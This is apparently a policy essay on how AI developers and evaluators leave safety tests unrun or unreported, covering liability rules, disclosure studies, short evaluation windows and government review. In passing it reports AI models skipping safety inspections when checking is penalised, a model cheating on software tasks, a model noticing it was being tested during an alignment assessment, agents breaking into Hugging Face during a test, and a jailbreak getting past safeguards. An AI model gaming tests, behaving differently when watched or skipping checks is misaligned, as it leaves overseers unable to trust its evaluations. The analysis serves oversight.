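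The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such software. Nearly all the published audits showed selection ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since those with worse ratios could have found reasons not to publish. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and likewise found that unclear definitions left companies and auditors to decide what it meant.

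An employer would have reason to publish nothing. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only if the city enforces them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

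The two cases suggest that companies avoid testing through whichever decision the law leaves to them. Chemical companies could choose whether to test, and many chemicals went untested. New York employers had to test if the law applied to them, but few said that it did. Neither case shows how often companies acted out of fear of the result, because no one could observe what they would have done if bad results had carried no penalty.

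### An experiment with AI models

When the decision-maker is an AI model, researchers can vary the penalty for knowing. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models hypothetical decisions about whether to deploy a system, such as a fraud detector. Each model could inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancellation earned nothing.

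In one part of the experiment, with 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no duties. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, the rate fell to between 18 and 72 percent, depending on the model. Duties had less effect. When inspection was free but came with a duty to fix any problem and possible delay or cancellation, two models still always inspected. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 90 percent and OpenAI's o3 to 40 percent. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 rose to 86 percent, so it seems to have been avoiding the loss of points more than the duty itself.

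Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because models had often skipped inspection in them, so the percentages don't show how often models would skip it in general. They also aren't evidence about firms, because a model choosing between points in a prompt has no shareholders or lawyers, and nobody can use its records in court. The experiment is more relevant to companies that let AI agents decide which checks to run, since even a modest penalty for checking might lead an agent to skip a check.

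### Duties to test, safe harbours and liability for failing to look

The most direct remedy is to require the test and fine developers that don't run it. In the worked example with the charge of 40, running a test that costs 10 leaves the developer 11 worse off than not testing. If the regulator catches one offender in five, the fine has to be more than 55 to make testing worthwhile. New York's fines and enforcement were probably far too weak to meet the equivalent threshold.

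A bigger difficulty is that the developer can comply by running a bad test. A test that never flags anything leaves the developer's expected cost at 20, compared with 21.0 for the accurate test, and is probably cheaper to run. The law therefore has to define what counts as a test. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are.

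Precise requirements can also lead companies to do only what is on the list. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous the smoke is. An AI developer required to run a particular question set would have no duty to find out what the model can do with tools and more time.

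A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. In the worked example, a safe harbour could cancel the charge of 40 for a developer that reports a positive result and adds safeguards. The test would be worth 5.8 again, so the developer would accept it for free but still wouldn't pay 10 for it. The EPA's cap on fines similarly got companies to submit reports they already had, which is different from getting them to run new tests.

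A more generous safe harbour would also excuse the developer from paying for harm that an accurate test missed. This raises the test's value only to 9.8, still just below its price. If the developer can choose the test, it could also pick one that never flags anything, release every model without safeguards and pay for no harm. That would be worth 20 to the developer and bring no benefit to society. The safe harbour should therefore depend on the quality of the test and on what the developer did with the result.

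Trout and colleagues propose similar protection for reports of things that have already gone wrong. They want a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on one NASA runs for aviation, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. This division is sensible. Severe incidents are hard to hide when victims can complain, so compulsory reporting gives companies less reason to stay ignorant. Near misses may never become known outside the company, so regulators depend on its willingness to report them.

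Rules can encourage testing by increasing a developer's liability when it fails to test, without reducing its liability when it does. Suppose a developer that skipped a reasonable test has to pay for all the harm its model causes, instead of 20 percent. Releasing the model untested and without safeguards would now cost it 100, so it would add safeguards for 60. With the test, its expected cost is 21.0 even if the charge of 40 still applies. The test is therefore worth 39 to the developer, which would willingly pay 10 for it. Wagner proposed a similar rule for chemicals. If a manufacturer hadn't done basic safety tests, courts would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness unless it could prove otherwise.

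Courts would have to decide which tests were reasonable, and a court that demanded every possible test would cause the over-testing that Kaplow and Shavell warned about. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that this problem disappears if courts expect a company to have information only when it was worth getting. A court would need something like the value-of-information calculation to apply that rule. Insurance can also weaken this kind of liability, because an insured company may still prefer to stay ignorant and let the insurer pay.

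Lawsuits are least useful for catastrophes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that liability is too weak when a company might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, while regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk. He concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For AI, this supports specifically requiring developers to test for the few dangers that could bankrupt any of them, and holding them liable if they fail to investigate the many smaller ones.

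Regulators could also require safeguards on every model until a test shows that they aren't needed. A developer that didn't test would then pay 60 for safeguards, so with the charge of 40 in place, the test would again be worth 39, and no one would have to sue. But a test that never flags anything would be worth slightly more to the developer, at 40. If the regulator also dropped the charge, the accurate test would be worth 45.8, making it the better choice if it cost at most 5.8 more to run than the other test. Good tests for dangerous capabilities will often cost more than that, and then someone other than the developer has to check that the test used could have found the danger.

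## Which risks go untested or unreported

Outsiders usually have to infer from a developer's publications which tests it ran. Several research groups have reviewed these publications in bulk. Their counts show which subjects developers leave out, but seldom whether someone ran a test and kept the result private.

### Seven kinds of social impact

The most detailed study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers effects on society rather than catastrophes. It examines what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and September 2025. It also draws on 248 sources published after release, mostly third-party papers and leaderboards, and on interviews with 10 people who work on models or evaluations.

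Each source received a score from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave about an impact. A report that mentioned no evaluation got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. A benchmark score with little explanation got 2. To get 3, a report had to describe the evaluation well enough for a reader to understand it and put the result in context. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and gave identical scores to 85 percent of them.

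Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This comparison makes developers look worse at describing their evaluations than they are. A release report got a zero for every subject it left out, while the third-party average includes only the subjects that each outsider chose to study. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros, and the study's data imply that the rest average roughly 1.7. Developers do give less detail than outsiders on the subjects they cover, but the larger problem is how many subjects they skip:

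| Kind of impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The last row concerns the working conditions of the people who label training data and filter out harmful material. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 percent) covered these conditions, and no third party did. Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes by asking it questions, but if developers don't disclose how many labellers they hired or what they paid them, more testing won't reveal it.

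The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 for the twelve released a year later, and to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The score for bias reporting fell less steadily, from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025.

Bias reporting then rose to 1.09 in a single quarter. The average across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66, with large gains for sensitive content and privacy. Environmental reporting kept falling, and labour stayed at zero. The quarter included only eleven models, so these changes could just reflect which companies released models in that period.

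A change in who releases models could also explain part of the long decline, because universities and nonprofits report more about environmental costs than companies do. But individual companies also report less than they used to. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

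### The reasons developers give

Five of the ten interviewees worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. The researchers found them through their own professional contacts, and seven were in the United States. The interviewees' answers suggest possible reasons for the gaps but can't show how common each reason is.

Some blamed a lack of methods. A university researcher said that no evaluations existed for bias because it depends so much on context, and a company evaluator called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Third parties had published 465 evaluations of bias, so the researcher probably meant that existing tests don't show whether a model will be fair in a particular use. Labour conditions are a better example of a subject where developers lack an agreed method.

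A nonprofit employee mentioned a lack of research staff, and someone at a start-up guessed that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. The scores give that guess little support. Nonprofits and companies both averaged 0.56 in their release reports, and academic developers averaged 0.77. xAI, a well-funded company, scored zero on all seven subjects for each of its three models.

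Others described reputational and political risk. A model designer at a company said they downplayed bias in the current political climate. Another company employee said of environmental impacts that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". This differs from the strategic ignorance described in the previous section, because a company can know its energy use and still not report it.

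The same model designer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This helps explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the companies that use it, so they ask about toxicity before they buy. Poor working conditions for data labellers don't affect how well the product works for those companies.

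Developers used to publish figures on their environmental impact, so a lack of methods doesn't convincingly explain why they stopped. Just stating which chips they used and for how long would have earned them a score of 1. Some details are hard to get because cloud providers may not reveal where a data centre is, and therefore how clean its electricity is, but that was also true in 2022. Loss of interest or fear of bad publicity fits the decline better.

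How to close a gap in testing or reporting depends on its cause. Research funding can produce a missing test method, but it won't get a company to publish a figure it would rather hide.

### What a score of zero can mean

Reuel and colleagues scored reporting, so a score of zero doesn't show that nobody ran a test. Some results appeared late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about 18 months after releasing it, and environmental information about Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 came out 6 to 18 months after release. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

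A score of 3, the maximum, doesn't mean the test was good, either. A developer can earn it by describing a badly designed bias test in enough detail. The researchers chose not to judge quality because so many reports gave too little information.

They also left out the evaluations that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research carry out with developers, because these deal with dangers such as biological misuse. The scores therefore don't measure how well a company tests for catastrophic risks. Anthropic averaged 0.51, below OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30, yet it regularly publishes long reports on dangerous capabilities. A company may put most of its effort into those dangers and little into the environment or labour, and a study of only one of these groups of risks would misrepresent its priorities.

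### Evidence on catastrophic risks

Nobody has published an equally detailed count for catastrophic risks. The nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of independent experts grades nine companies in several areas. In the summer edition, three companies received a C+ for risk assessment, one a D+, one a D− and four an F.

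The best grades for sharing information were higher, at B+ and two B−. The panel used different indicators for each area, so the grades aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that the more open companies also have problems with the assessments themselves, which more disclosure would not fix.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. That makes these companies' tests less valuable, because fewer decisions now depend on the results.

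The index is less useful for finding a particular missing test. A company that tested thoroughly for biological risks and ignored loss of control could get the same risk assessment grade as one that did a mediocre job of both. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs. The panel also depends partly on what companies choose to tell it. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that the institute considered it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time.

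Another approach is to count test questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and compared them with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions, after agreeing well with human experts on a sample of 597. The researchers then decided which of these abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the code's four main risks:

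| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 17 on such weapons |
| Loss of control | 844 | 5 on autonomy, and none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

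Prandi and colleagues describe manipulation as extensively covered, at 88 percent of all questions, but nearly all of those questions are about factual errors or social bias. The largest benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions, and a wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, concern the ability to manipulate people. Similarly, most of the questions counted towards loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories, which is weak evidence about whether a model will obey its developers.

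The study shows that high scores on popular benchmarks provide almost no information about the worst dangers. A system card can therefore include dozens of results but no evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

But the study's six benchmarks don't include the specialised tests that developers use for these dangers, so the results don't support Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that developers are "flying blind". The researchers list SecureBio's tests among those used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but don't count them. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test alone has 19 times as many questions as the study found on all four kinds of weapon together.

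Counting questions also gives little or no weight to the most expensive tests. Active Site's laboratory trial would add nothing to the count, and AISI's simulated network attack might add one. A count weighted by cost or expert time would be more informative, but developers rarely publish those figures.

### What model cards contain

A model card is a document that describes a single model. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, along with the documentation of five leading models. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's design, test scores and computing needs, and about 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The documents used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so a reader could easily overlook information that was there.

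Three language models then scored the public documentation of 50 AI models against a checklist, which cost less than $3 in total. The documentation lost the most points for deception (148 out of 200), hallucination (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50.

Such a check would be easy to run on every release, but its errors are likely to lower developers' scores. A program searched the web for the documents, so a developer could lose points for something it had published if the program failed to find it. A person should confirm that a test is missing before accusing a developer of leaving it out.

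Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need good documentation more than most because developers can't recall them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2 percent included something specifically about safety. Downloads had almost no relationship with how much information a card contained about safety, use and licensing, so user demand doesn't seem to be improving documentation.

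Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords. They found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the documentation of 256 models, and terms related to information security in 288. One keyword was enough for a model to count, so a sentence warning against using it to make weapons would count as much as a report of expert testing. The researchers also found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, but no description of how anyone tested the model or what went wrong.

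A company's rating can depend heavily on the checklist used. xAI earned about 80 percent of the points in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored zero on all seven social impacts, and failed the AI Safety Index. These results differ partly because the studies covered different models at different times. But *AI Transparency Atlas* also gives a lot of weight to subjects that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on, such as refusals and attempts to break them. It gives one point in 100 to energy use and none to the working conditions of data labellers. Readers should check whether a rating covers the danger they care about before using it.

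### Making missing details visible

Some of the researchers behind the social impact study have built a tool that shows readers what a published result leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It first identifies where sources use different names for the same model or benchmark. It then links each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring method that produced it, because two scores with the same label may not measure the same thing.

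Each card answers four questions about a result:

- Does it include the settings that someone would need to run the test again?
- How much of a 28-item description of the benchmark has anyone filled in?
- Did the developer report the result, or did someone independent?
- If there are several results, did the testers use the same set-up, and do the scores agree?

The tool lists missing items instead of leaving blanks that a reader might not notice. It explains the gap for non-specialists in a sentence, for instance that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It doesn't give grades or otherwise penalise developers.

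In the first analysis, 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on how much text the model could write was missing from 95.6 percent. None of the results for agent tasks included the limits testers had placed on each run. If the token limit isn't reported, a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the model failed or ran out of tokens.

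Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the 181 cases where the tool could compare the same measure across several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5 percent. A developer's score could therefore be quite different if someone else ran the test.

The typical benchmark had 10.7 percent of its description filled in, or about 3 of 28 items. This figure may be too low, because only a third of the benchmarks had a matching description for the software to draw on. Some of the missing settings may also be in a developer's own report but not in the databases and leaderboards that supply the software, so readers who rely on those sources still won't find them.

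A card can be complete even if the test it describes is weak. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, too few for long attacks, and reports every setting. The tool would find nothing missing, and anyone who repeated the test would get the same misleadingly low score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness measure covers how adequately a test is documented, not how rigorous it is. Someone who understands hacking would still have to judge whether the token limit was high enough.

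The tool also needs a published result. If nobody tested a model for self-replication, the tool has no score to flag as poorly documented. Readers can tell that a planned test never took place only if the developer registered its plan in advance. Evaluation Cards has a space for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the analysis.

### Recording the tests that were left out

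Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found no release report that openly stated an evaluation had not been done. They would have scored such a report 0, the same as one that left the subject out. Yet such a statement can be short, as SecureBio's disclosure about jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 shows.

A test plan should therefore have an entry for each omitted test. Here is one for an invented model, whose testers ran AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each but had to use a low token limit:

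| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Danger, and the decision it affects | Long attacks on computer networks; whether to release the model to everyone |
| What happened to the test | The team ran a shortened version, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt instead of 50 million |
| Reason | The developer's token allowance was too small |
| What the full test would have needed | About $34,000 more in computing, and a larger allowance |
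| Evidence used instead | Results at the lower limit, where success was still rising by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens |
| What remains unknown | Whether the model can complete attacks that need longer attempts |
| Precaution until someone runs the test | Only vetted customers get access, and the filters on hacking requests stay on |
| Who decided, and when | The head of testing, on 3 March, two days before the first results |
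| When to reconsider | Before the developer widens access |

The second row should distinguish between tests that nobody ran, tests that gave no reliable answer and tests whose results the developer is withholding. It should also include tests that the team shortened, since readers may otherwise assume they were run in full.

"Limited resources" is too vague for the third row. It could mean that nobody has invented a suitable test, that the only qualified expert was busy, or that managers preferred an earlier release. The entry should also allow for less comfortable reasons, such as the fear of bad publicity that the interviewees described. The date helps a reader judge whether to believe the reason, because a team that drops a test before seeing any results probably needed to save effort, while a team that stops halfway through may have disliked what it was finding.

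The entry on precautions prevents a missing result from counting as a good one. If the team can't name any precaution, it should at least write down why it considers the danger unlikely enough to accept.

No team can list every test it might have run, so a reasonable rule is to make an entry for each danger named in the developer's own policy or in the law, each test the team planned and then dropped, and each test it ran on the previous model but not on this one. If the developer had stopped testing for environmental impact and bias, the third kind of entry would have revealed the decline in reporting on them with each release. If it was still running those tests, it would have had to say that it was withholding the results.

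Publishing every entry in full could show attackers which risks nobody has tested, and the entries could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. Developers will therefore be tempted to keep the entries vague. They could instead give the full record to a regulator or an auditor with the right clearance, and publish a shorter version that gives each risk's general subject, the reason it was not tested and the date for reconsidering that decision. The regulator or auditor can then check whether the short version is fair and whether anyone ran the test when that date came.

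## What is dropped when time and access run short

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, while testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved described the tests as less thorough and under-resourced, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

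The comparison may exaggerate the change, because it sets the whole testing period for one model against the time some testers had with another. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply is reasonable for question sets, but less convincing for the tests OpenAI was accused of skipping.

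### The slowest tests go first

OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these tests, staff fine-tune the model on relevant material to see what it could do for a determined person who did the same. The tests require custom datasets, outside experts and computing power. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models.

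Readers could check part of that claim in OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, which mentioned that an older model, GPT-4o, could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI answered that there is no agreed standard for fine-tuning in tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

Long tests are the most likely to be lost when time runs short. Suppose a team has ten working days and plans to run three tests side by side: question sets that take one day, agent tasks that take four, and a fine-tuning test that takes eight. The model arrives three days late, and the release date doesn't change. The team can still finish the question sets and agent tasks but not the fine-tuning test, so losing 30 percent of the time leaves it with no evidence from that test. If the team had prepared the training material in advance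 and cut the test to six days, it would have finished all three.

Unless a team has chosen beforehand what to drop, it will drop the longest tests when time runs short, and these are often the ones that would have caught what the quick tests miss. A test plan should therefore state which tests the team will give up if it loses two days, or five.

The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Both could be right about different models, because further training might change very little or might add an ability that nobody then tests for.

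Axios reported in July 2026 that some evaluators now want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release. A developer short of time could combine the two by running its slow tests on a late checkpoint and its quick tests on both that checkpoint and the finished model. If the quick scores changed by more than chance would explain, it could then repeat a slow test.

### Sharing one connection

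Fifteen months after the report about o3, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited how much text the model would process. They reached the limit quickly and couldn't run large evaluations before the release.

Suppose five testers have four days and share a connection that processes 2 million tokens a minute. If they split it equally and it runs without interruption, each gets about 2.3 billion tokens. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each takes up to 0.9 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, which fits. With a limit of 50 million, it takes up to 17.75 billion, or about 31 days of one tester's share. The tester will choose the lower limit, even though it won't show what models can do on long attacks.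 More money wouldn't help, because only the developer can raise the cap on the connection's speed.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He calls short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks "downstream of this problem". If he is right, evaluators will complain publicly less than conditions warrant, since one that objects to getting only four days may get none next time. That would also explain why so many complaints are anonymous.

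### What testers could not conclude

An anonymous complaint that tests have become less thorough may well be true, but nobody can match it to a missing result. A named evaluator's statement about a particular model is better evidence, because readers can see which danger it leaves open. The following cases come from SecureBio's reports, NPR's account of the Astra assessment, and gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, which quotes a passage about Apollo's work:

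| Model and evaluator | Time | Access | What remained open | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | About 22 hours of open-ended expert work, alongside fixed tests | Biological content filters off | How accurately the released product refuses requests | The filters were off |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | Nine protein-design tasks within the same assessment | Biological content filters off | How well the model designs proteins | It refused most of the tasks too often |
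| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio | BioTIER, the refusal test, ran after the limited release | The version for launch, and one without learned refusals | How well the model refuses, at the time when the first customers got it | The test came too late |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | Four business days, after an agreement for five | Before public release | Whatever SecureBio cut from its original scope | Too little time |
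| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research | Preliminary testing only | Before public release | Whether the model is misaligned | It often said that it was being tested |

This sample is small and favours evaluators that disclose the limits of their work. SecureBio appears four times because it publishes what it could not establish. A developer whose evaluators don't disclose such limits would not appear, however little time it gave them.

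In two of these cases the evaluator had results but declined to draw a conclusion. SecureBio had too few protein-design runs left after the refusals. Apollo found no serious misalignment in Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

The formula for a test that finds nothing shows why Apollo was right to hold back. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned. If the test would expose a misaligned model 60 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to 4.3 percent. If a misaligned model would usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the test exposed it only 5 percent of the time, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 9.5 percent, and publishing that result as a pass would mislead people.

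Anthropic had other evidence about Opus 4.6. The model's system card describes a broad alignment assessment that included Anthropic's own investigations of evaluation awareness, sabotage and other subjects. METR (2026) later reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to carry out sabotage. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this, which drew on simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use and external testing.

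Apollo's result provides almost no support for the first claim and is a reason to examine the second more closely. It doesn't refute either, because a model can notice a test without having anything to hide. Studying a model's internal workings or monitoring its real work also depends less on whether the model believes it is being tested. But a count of the outside evaluators on a system card should exclude those that reached no conclusion.

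Cheating causes a similar problem in tests of ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A high score may then show only that the model found a way around the task. Somebody has to read the records to find out, and a team with four days has little time to do so.

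### Thirty days for the government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that offers the US government much longer access to AI models than most independent evaluators get. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

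An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days for review. Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026) reports that many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

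The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer could offer three and still comply. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but exceptional at virology would not qualify. Testing for biological risks would still be left to outside evaluators, who have only a few days. The order gives independent evaluators no access during the government's access period, though the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

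The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but concedes that this would take more time and resources.

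The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a normal review lasts, or what happens when the agencies and a developer disagree about the result.

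### Releases that waited

The government's two best-known interventions came before the framework was ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak that let the model search for security flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version Anthropic had given to trusted organisations without those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

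The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory also tested Anthropic's new safety filter, but this extra testing came after the public had used the model for three days.

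The case for intervening is disputed. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models would. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. If a threshold had been set in advance, Anthropic could have tested against it before 9 June, though the decision might still have been wrong.

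OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of a release that waited for tests. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and opened the model to everyone on 9 July. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Without the staged release, SecureBio's BioTIER result would also have come too late for the decision on wider access.

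People disagree about whether OpenAI had a choice. A White House official told Axios that companies need no permission and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the threat can't be the whole explanation.

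Critics of the request included David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that restricting access would undermine the strategy of winning a global race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI now requires the strictest level of security for any work with its Astra models because they may have critical hacking abilities. It reported that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. Some training and evaluation already met the requirement, and OpenAI would move safety and alignment work first.

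A pause in work can delay tests along with everything else. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so developers now have to consider whether a test is safe to run as well as whether they have time for it. A team that plans to test a model's hacking ability should book a secure environment as early as it books its experts.

OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow releases. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek had also expected customers to wait longer for new agents. OpenAI has also said it will argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These delays show that a release date can move when the government asks or when the developer has had a serious accident, but not that it will move because an outside evaluator needs another week.

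### Which explanations fit the cases

Competition is the usual explanation for short evaluation windows, and some evidence for this is public. In April 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI had written into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Releases have also become more frequent. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier models at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in the first part of 2026. A 30-day review would take up 18 percent of the 2023 gap and 61 percent of the 2026 gap.

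A company can allow 30 days of testing without releasing fewer models. If it waits 30 days with every model and trains the next one meanwhile, its releases will still be 49 days apart, but each will come out 30 days later. That delay puts it behind rivals that don't wait, as in the race models.

Access terms explain more of the documented cases than competition does. Competition can explain why OpenAI's testers had so few days, but not why one test was kept and another dropped. OpenAI controlled how many days SecureBio had with Astra and when the first customers got GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of GPT-5.5 without learned refusals would probably have saved the protein-design tasks, and SecureBio did get such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The complaints about shared connections also support the access explanation, though most of the people making them are anonymous.

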